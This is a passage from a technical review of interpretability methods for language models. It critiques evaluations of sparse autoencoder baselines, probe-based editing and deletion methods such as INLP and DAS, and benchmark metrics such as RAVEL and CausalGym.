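| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues report that their baselines score slightly lower than fully trained dictionaries, with 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, in which one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. These results are a serious problem for anyone who treats a high score as proof that a dictionary found the network's features. But the paper's conclusion that the baselines "match" trained dictionaries is too strong, for several reasons.

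The headline comparisons use different versions. The frozen decoder did best on one-latent probing, and the soft-frozen decoder did best on variance explained and on a test of editing the model's answers. The frozen encoder did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

The gap also depends on the layer. At layer 19, a probe reading one latent scored 0.73 with the frozen decoder and 0.81 with the fully trained dictionary. Guessing would score 0.5, so it is fairer to compare the gains over 0.5, which are 0.23 and 0.31. The frozen decoder's gain is about three quarters of the trained dictionary's.

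Most importantly, other parts of these dictionaries were still trained. A sparse probe reads only the latents, which come from the encoder, and the encoder in the frozen-decoder version was trained on 500 million tokens. Chanin showed how little the decoder matters here by shuffling the directions of a finished dictionary, so that each latent had the wrong one. The score for five latents was 0.857, compared with 0.858 before the shuffle. The frozen-decoder result is therefore very weak evidence about whether random directions are as good as learned ones for reading a property.

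The frozen encoder is a better control for probing. Chanin tested a stricter version with random weights, adjusting only a single threshold to keep the usual number of latents active. With a probe reading five latents, this version scored 0.744 on a reduced set of datasets, where the trained dictionary scored 0.858. Training helps, but the random dictionary achieves about two thirds of the trained dictionary's improvement over guessing.

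Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match any concept by chance. A rough calculation supports this. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with a given concept's direction, but the best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09. Suppose the noise is equal in all directions and each class's mean is four standard deviations from the boundary, so that a probe along the concept's own direction almost never makes a mistake. A typical random direction is then 53% accurate, and the best one is about 65% accurate. Testing on held-out data would not reveal that the match arose by chance, because the best direction does carry some information about the concept.

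In a separate experiment with synthetic data, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four types of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them for the most common features. The test is hard, because even a sparse decoder that knew the true directions would need roughly 200 dimensions to recover the feature values reliably. Still, the directions could be learned, since the fourth type found 43% of them, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. A researcher probing for a rare property therefore can't assume that any latent is dedicated to it.

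### How large a difference has to be

Small differences between such scores may also be noise. Chanin ran the SAEBench measures five times on the same dictionary, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. If s is the standard deviation of a score over those runs, two dictionaries tested once each must differ by about

2.78 · √2 · s ≈ 3.93s

for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 is the usual factor for a standard deviation estimated from five runs.

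For the original one-latent probing measure, s is 0.009, so two scores must differ by at least 0.035 to count as different. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 would be too small if each score came from a single run. The required gap is 0.012 for five latents and 0.004 for one latent on the 113 datasets.

Korznikov and colleagues used three seeds, but their scores also varied a lot between seeds, by 0.026 for the trained dictionary and 0.014 for the frozen decoder. By my calculation, their result is compatible with anything from a small advantage for the frozen decoder to an eight-point advantage for the trained dictionary. Finding no significant difference with so few seeds is weak evidence that there is none.

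Retraining the dictionaries adds more noise. Chanin trained four variants of one type of dictionary with three seeds each, and a different variant scored best on the original one-latent measure for each seed. The rankings of these dictionaries also changed with k, with a correlation of −0.4 between the rankings at k = 1 and k = 10. A paper that reports a single k from a single training run could easily recommend the wrong variant.

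A probing score with little noise may still not reflect how well a dictionary recovers the true features, so Chanin also trained 35 dictionaries on synthetic activations with known features. He compared each dictionary's probing score with the average cosine between its directions and the true ones. For probes that predict a single feature, the correlation was 0.70 with one latent, 0.76 with four and 0.49 with sixteen. It fell at sixteen because probes on almost every dictionary were over 99% accurate, although the average cosine ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. For targets that combine two or three features, the correlation kept rising, from 0.48 with one latent to 0.87 with sixteen. The best k therefore depends on whether the property corresponds to one feature or several. Researchers usually don't know this, so they should report the whole curve of scores against k.

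Two other SAEBench measures did much worse. Both delete the latents most associated with a property and check how probe accuracy changes. One of them, spurious correlation removal, gave a lower score to a perfect dictionary, with the true directions and exact feature values, than to 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries. With 500 latents deleted, both measures gave lower scores to dictionaries the longer they had trained. Chanin recommends against using either measure.

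## Testing whether a direction changes only the target property

When features overlap, the best direction for reading a feature is usually not the right one for changing it. Researchers often treat the two directions as the same when they test whether a network uses a property. They change the activations along the direction a probe uses to read the property, then observe the output.

### Reading and changing a feature take different directions

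Take the earlier example with feature directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), where the probe v = (1, −0.75) returns f₁ exactly. Suppose a researcher makes the smallest change to the activations that raises this probe's output by 1:

v / (v · v) = (0.64, −0.48) = w₁ − 0.6w₂

The change raises f₁ by 1, but it also lowers f₂ by 0.6. An edit along the probe's direction therefore has a large off-target effect, even though the probe has no off-target response. Adding w₁ instead would change only f₁.

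Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, raised this problem for brain recordings, where correlated noise has the same effect as overlapping features. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* illustrates it with two measurements: the target minus some noise, and the noise alone. Their sum equals the target, so the best predictor gives both the same weight, although the second measurement is unrelated to the target.

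Neuroscientists correct for this with the Haufe transformation, which replaces each weight with the covariance between that measurement and the predictor's output. For a probe, this gives the direction

a = Cov(h, v · h) / Var(v · h)

In the example with two features, a equals w₁ if the features vary independently. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the readout direction a filter and the difference between the class averages a pattern. As the noise within each class becomes more correlated, the filter rotates away from the pattern, and the two coincide only if the noise is the same in all directions. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows the same divergence in a simulation with two-dimensional activations.

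The transformation corrects for overlap, but not for features that occur together. In the earlier example of two correlated features, it gives a = w₁ + 0.8w₂ even for a perfect probe, and adding that vector would raise both features.

### Why unregularized probes favour quiet directions

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, identify another reason why a probe's direction can be a bad one to edit. They rotate the activations into their principal components, whose coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset. The regression then splits into a separate problem for each component. If z is the coordinate along one component and f is the target, both centred on zero, the probe's weight w minimises

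Σⱼ (wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

where λ is the ridge penalty. Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by the number of examples n gives

w = cov(z, f) / (var(z) + λ/n)

Without a penalty, a component's weight is its covariance with the target divided by its variance alone. A component unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it by chance, typically σ_z σ_f / √n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component z and the target f. Its weight is therefore about σ_f / (σ_z √n), which grows without limit as σ_z approaches zero.

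Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. One component has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.3 with the target, so its weight is 0.6/4 = 0.15. A second component, unrelated to the target, has a standard deviation of 0.01 and typically gets a weight of 1.1. This larger weight turns the probe's direction 82 degrees away from the useful one but moves the predictions by only about 0.01. With λ = 10,000, the weights become 0.11 and 0.00009, and the probe's direction nearly matches the useful one.

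Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. The prompt gave a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so the next digit was the decade. They fitted probes for the birth year to layer 8, then tested each direction with an interchange intervention, which copies one component of the activation from a source prompt into a base prompt:

h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

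Here v has length 1. If the model uses this direction for birth years, the edit should move its answer from the base person's decade to the source person's. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the model's expected decade after the edit and the source person's decade.

The comparison includes two probes and distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction such that swapping activations between inputs along it has the desired effect on the output. Probe loss is the mean squared error in predicting birth year, with birth years rescaled to have a variance of 1.

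| Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along it | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The least-squares probe fits best, but editing along its direction gives a loss of 13.7, the same as not intervening. Emneby and colleagues then used DAS to search all combinations of the 100 components that this probe weighted most heavily, and found no direction that affected the output.

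Ordinary validation would have caught the problem here, because the least-squares probe had a higher held-out loss than the ridge probe (0.38 against 0.28). It would not have caught the problem in the other experiment, which used a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. There, the least-squares probe had about a tenth of the ridge probe's held-out loss, but its direction had almost no effect on the output. However, 91.5% of its squared weight was on one component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, which may be little more than rounding error. This is a good reason to always fit probes with a penalty, but it makes the experiment a less realistic example of a misleading probe.

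The ridge result on Llama-2-7B is also less impressive than it looks, because an edit that only erased the birth year would lower the loss too. If two people's decades are independent and have variance s², their mean squared difference is 2s², while their mean squared distance from the average decade is s². If erasing the year made the model always answer with the average decade, the loss would therefore fall from 13.7 to about 6.9. This assumes that the model's unedited answers vary as much as the true decades. If they vary less, the loss after erasing would be higher. Emneby and colleagues also plot the change in each answer against the change expected from the source's birth year, but erasing the year would also produce an upward slope, because both changes depend on the base person's decade. Copying the component's average value, instead of the source's value, would show how much of the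 improvement comes from erasing.

A stronger penalty can also make a probe rely more on correlated features, as described earlier, so it is not always better. On Llama-2-7B, intervention loss fell and then rose as λ increased. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing λ by intervention loss, but their theory covers only regression on continuous targets, and most probes are logistic.

### Deleting a property

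Many researchers delete a property instead of changing its value. If the network then does its task worse, they conclude that it was using the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this method to the language model BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which involves training a linear classifier for a property, deleting the directions it used, and repeating both steps on what remains until no classifier does noticeably better than always giving the most common label.

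Deleting enough directions will damage any network, so "Amnesic Probing" includes two controls. The first deletes the same number of random directions. The second, the selectivity control, attaches the correct label for the deleted property to each edited activation and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage.

The table shows how accurately BERT predicted words that were visible in its input. Its original accuracy was about 94%.

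| Deleted property | Probe accuracy before | Directions deleted | Random directions deleted instead | Property deleted | Label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |

Coarse parts of speech are the clearest success. Deleting them lowered the model's score by 32 points, compared with 4 for random directions, and restoring the labels reversed the drop. A probe could also read phrase starts well, but deleting them did not lower the score. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the size of the drop, although six properties are too few to establish much.

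Elazar and colleagues also conclude that dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role, are important for predicting words, but this claim is much harder to support. They deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and random deletions did nearly as much damage. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, both kinds of deletion left accuracy at 4.67%, so by their own rule that test gives no evidence that the model used the labels.

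The selectivity control is also easy to pass. Retraining with the labels raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even without any deletion, so full recovery would mean about 97 or 98% accuracy, and the result for fine-grained parts of speech is lower. A deletion could also remove unrelated information and still pass if the retrained layer can compensate for the loss.

The average activations for K labels differ along at most K − 1 directions. Deleting those directions makes the averages equal, after which no linear probe can have a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activations. This method, called mean projection, needs at most 40 directions to make the 41 dependency labels linearly unreadable, not hundreds. A related method, LEACE, achieves the same result with the smallest possible change to the activations. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions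 in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that both methods remove information in a more targeted way than INLP, which also makes random changes to the activations. Both can still remove correlated features, since those also contribute to the difference between the averages.

### When the property is still there

A more common shortcut is to delete only the probe's direction. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang shows why this cannot test whether the network needs the property. Suppose the layer stores a two-valued property y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y perfectly. Since the layer still contains y, the network may fail because it used the first copy or keep working because it used the second.

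Overlap between features can also leave a property readable after a deletion, even when the property has no duplicate. In the example with w₁ and w₂, deleting the probe's direction v leaves the value 0.6f₁ + f₂, from which a new probe can still predict f₁ with an R² of 0.26. Deleting w₁ instead removes f₁ completely and leaves f₂ readable at 80% of its former strength. In the example with two copies of y, deleting the difference of class means would remove both copies, because that difference points along (1, 1). Jiang's criticism therefore applies to deleting a probe's weights, but not to every deletion of a single direction.

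Jiang trained five types of small network, with four layers of 128 dimensions, on three tasks:

- tracking whether a binary string so far contains an odd or even number of ones (parity);
- tracking the result of a series of permutations;
- counting how many brackets are open.

Four random seeds for each combination gave 60 networks. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of them. On the bracket task, the transformer lost nearly a third of its accuracy after the same deletion, even though the bracket count was still perfectly readable.

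He then used INLP to delete up to 100 directions and compared the damage with that from equally many random ones. He measured damage as a relative drop, (A − A_deleted) / (A − chance), where A is the network's original accuracy and A_deleted is its accuracy after the deletion. These are four of the fifteen results:

| Task and network | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Relative drop | Drop for random directions |
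|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations, transformer | 96 | 0.19 (0.17) | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 (0.50) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.86 (0.50) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.93 | 0.59 |

On parity and permutations, deleting a single direction reduced performance by at most 4.9%, which on its own would have suggested that the networks did not need the information. The larger deletions reduced performance by at least 78% in nine of the ten combinations. For the first two rows, this is strong evidence that the networks need something in the deleted directions.

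In the LSTM row, the network lost almost all of its performance, although a new probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy. Jiang argues that a drop is not evidence that the network needs a property if the property is still readable, so this drop shows only that the network depended on the deleted directions. The bracket row has a different weakness, because deleting 100 random directions out of 128 is itself very damaging. Deleting only 32 gives a much fairer comparison, with drops of 0.83 for INLP directions and 0.04 for random ones.

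Jiang got similar results on parity after fine-tuning two pretrained language models on the tasks. Pythia-160M lost 71% and Mamba-130M lost 89%, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% for random directions. But only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs reached the point where a linear probe was at chance.

Even a complete linear deletion has limits. In one small Mamba network, a new linear probe for parity scored 51% after 23 directions were deleted, but the network still solved the task well. It may have used a nonlinear code that no linear probe could read.

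Random directions can also be too easy a comparison if the activations vary less along them than along the probe's direction. Jiang therefore also used random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. Deleting any one of these caused a drop of at most 0.4%, so variance did not explain the larger drops from deleting probe directions. In the pretrained Mamba model, by contrast, the parity probe's direction had no more variance than a random one. Deleting it had no effect, as expected for the quiet directions that Emneby and colleagues describe.

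### Scoring the intended change and the side effects

Canby and colleagues, whose intervention selectivity was defined at the start, train their validation probes on data where the target and the other property vary independently. They calculate completeness from a validation probe's predictions for the target itself. For an edit meant to change a property to a new value, it is

c = 1 − TV(P_after, P_goal)

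where P_goal gives the new value a probability of 1 and TV is the total variation distance. For a deletion, P_goal gives all K values equal probability, and c = 1 − (K/(K − 1)) · TV(P_after, P_goal). They combine completeness and selectivity into a reliability score, R = 2cs/(c + s).

They tested this on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", hiding the verb. The edit was supposed to change whether the subject, "boy", was singular or plural without affecting "keys". In the last layer, the best methods of three kinds scored as follows:

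| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep: moves activations across linear classifiers' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM: follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP: deletes directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so their scores differ because of how each method uses them. Canby and colleagues suggest that deletion scores badly because no real sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the validation probes are applied to activations unlike any they were trained on. The low score may therefore reflect errors in the probes as much as problems with the deletion. Gradient-based methods were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9.

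Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so an edit that does nothing scores close to zero. A method could still score well by changing the validation probes' predictions without changing anything the network uses. Training these probes separately from the ones used to make the edit reduces this risk but does not remove it, since probes trained on similar data may rely on the same directions, even if the network does not use them. For BERT, the more reliable methods generally had a larger effect on the verb it predicted, which is somewhat reassuring. Selectivity also covers only the properties that the researcher tests. An edit could garble the model's representation of the rest of the sentence without lowering the selectivity score, as long as the output of the validation probe for "keys" stayed the same.

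*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* applies the same scores to Llama-3-8B and reports a perfect completeness score of 1 for its own method. If several methods reach that score, they have to be compared on selectivity, so the choice of non-target properties matters even more.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, measure the model's answers directly, without validation probes. For example, they copy the part of the activation that supposedly stores a city's continent from "Tokyo" into a prompt about Paris. If the prompt asks for the continent, the answer should become Asia. If it asks what people in Paris speak, the answer should still be French. This gives two scores:

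- **Cause** is the share of edits after which the model gives the source's value for the target attribute.
- **Isolation** is the share of edits after which it still gives the original value for another attribute, averaged over the other attributes.

The overall score is the average of the Cause and Isolation scores. On Llama-2-7B, with test entities that did not appear in training, replacing the whole activation scored 40.5%, sparse autoencoders 48.6% and DAS 56.5%. A version of DAS also trained to preserve the other attributes scored highest, at 60.1%.

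These scores are weaker than they look, because an edit that does nothing would score higher than the sparse autoencoders. Huang and colleagues generally require that the test include only prompts the model answers correctly. On those prompts, an edit that does nothing has an isolation score of 100%, so the simple average of its two scores is at least 50%. Using the harmonic mean or reporting only the two separate scores would have prevented this. *SAEBench* (2025) keeps the simple average when it applies the same test to sparse autoencoders.

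The best DAS version could also do well by protecting only the attributes in its training objective, so a fairer test would hold out some attributes as well as entities. Even with this training, DAS could not separate a city's country from its language, or latitude from longitude. Five supervised methods with different objectives had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the model stores them together and that a low isolation score can reflect the network rather than a failure of the method.

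### Can the method create the effect?

DAS trains directly on the outputs that researchers use to judge it, so it may find a way to force the desired answer even if the network normally computes that answer differently.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives an example with three neurons. The first equals the input x but doesn't affect the output. The second has a weight of 2 in the output but is always 0. The third also equals x, and the output normally equals it. Copying the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the activations for another input x′ adds (x′ − x)/2 to each of the first two neurons. This changes the output from x to x′, just as replacing the third neuron's value would. The edit has this effect because it uses variation in the first neuron to change the second, which is normally constant.

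A researcher can detect this illusion by removing the part of the direction that later layers do not read and repeating the edit. In the example, this leaves only the second neuron, which is 0 for every input, so copying it has no effect. An edit that kept its effect would have been evidence against an illusion.

Emneby and colleagues argue that they limit this risk by copying only component values that occur in the source, but this does not rule it out. In the three-neuron example, the copied component also has a natural value, yet it pushes the second neuron away from 0. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes the same point in general terms, noting that such an edit is never larger than the natural difference between the two activations.

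Another test compares a direction's effect with the effect of replacing the whole activation. In a task where a language model must choose between two names, intervening on an illusory direction in one layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while replacing that layer's whole output increased it by only 8%. But *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a direction the original researchers considered genuine also had a larger effect than replacing the whole activation. A larger effect is therefore grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove that a direction is illusory. Some researchers also argue that effects through a dormant pathway can still be meaningful.

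Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, adapted control tasks from probing to measure how much of an effect the method could produce for any output. They used 29 grammatical tasks with pairs of inputs such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", which should lead to "is" and "are". After copying one component from the source s to the base b, they calculated the log odds-ratio

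log [ p(y_b | b) / p(y_s | b) × p_edit(y_s | b, s) / p_edit(y_b | b, s) ]

where y_b and y_s are the correct next words for the base and the source. A value of 0 means no effect, and a value of 3 means that the edit multiplied the odds of the source's word by about 20. In the control task, the pairs stay the same, but the words to be produced become "dog" and "give". Selectivity is the log odds-ratio on the real task minus the one on the control.

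| Method, on Pythia-6.9B | Log odds-ratio | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of class means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has by far the largest effect, but most of it disappears after subtracting the control, and the linear probe then has a larger effect than DAS. Arora and colleagues also found that DAS had an effect on an untrained Pythia-1B. These results largely support the objection, because an edit can strongly change the output of a network that has learned nothing about grammar.

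However, the control changes the training objective for DAS but not for the probe. A probe is trained only on which of the two classes each input belongs to, and the classes stay the same when "is" and "are" are replaced with "dog" and "give". It therefore finds the same direction in both tasks, and nothing in its training would make that direction promote the arbitrary words. DAS trains a new direction to produce them. The control is thus useful for measuring how well DAS can force arbitrary outputs, but the probe's higher selectivity is weak evidence that it found a better direction.

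CausalGym's selectivity also does not test whether an intervention leaves other properties unchanged. The two inputs in a pair differ only in the target property, so a method could copy the entire activation and still score well. These pairs also could not show whether a direction for the subject's number carries gender or tense as well. The RAVEL isolation score tests for such side effects but has no control with arbitrary outputs, so the two tests work best together.

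The ridge probe also provides evidence for DAS that does not depend on DAS's training objective. On Llama-2-7B, the probe's direction was 26 degrees from the DAS direction, whereas two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would almost always be within 3 degrees of a right angle. Emneby and colleagues fitted the ridge probes only to predict birth years. They used interventions just to choose among about a dozen penalties, and that choice could not have produced such close agreement by chance. DAS probably did find a direction related to birth years in this model, even if part of its effect on the answers was artificial.
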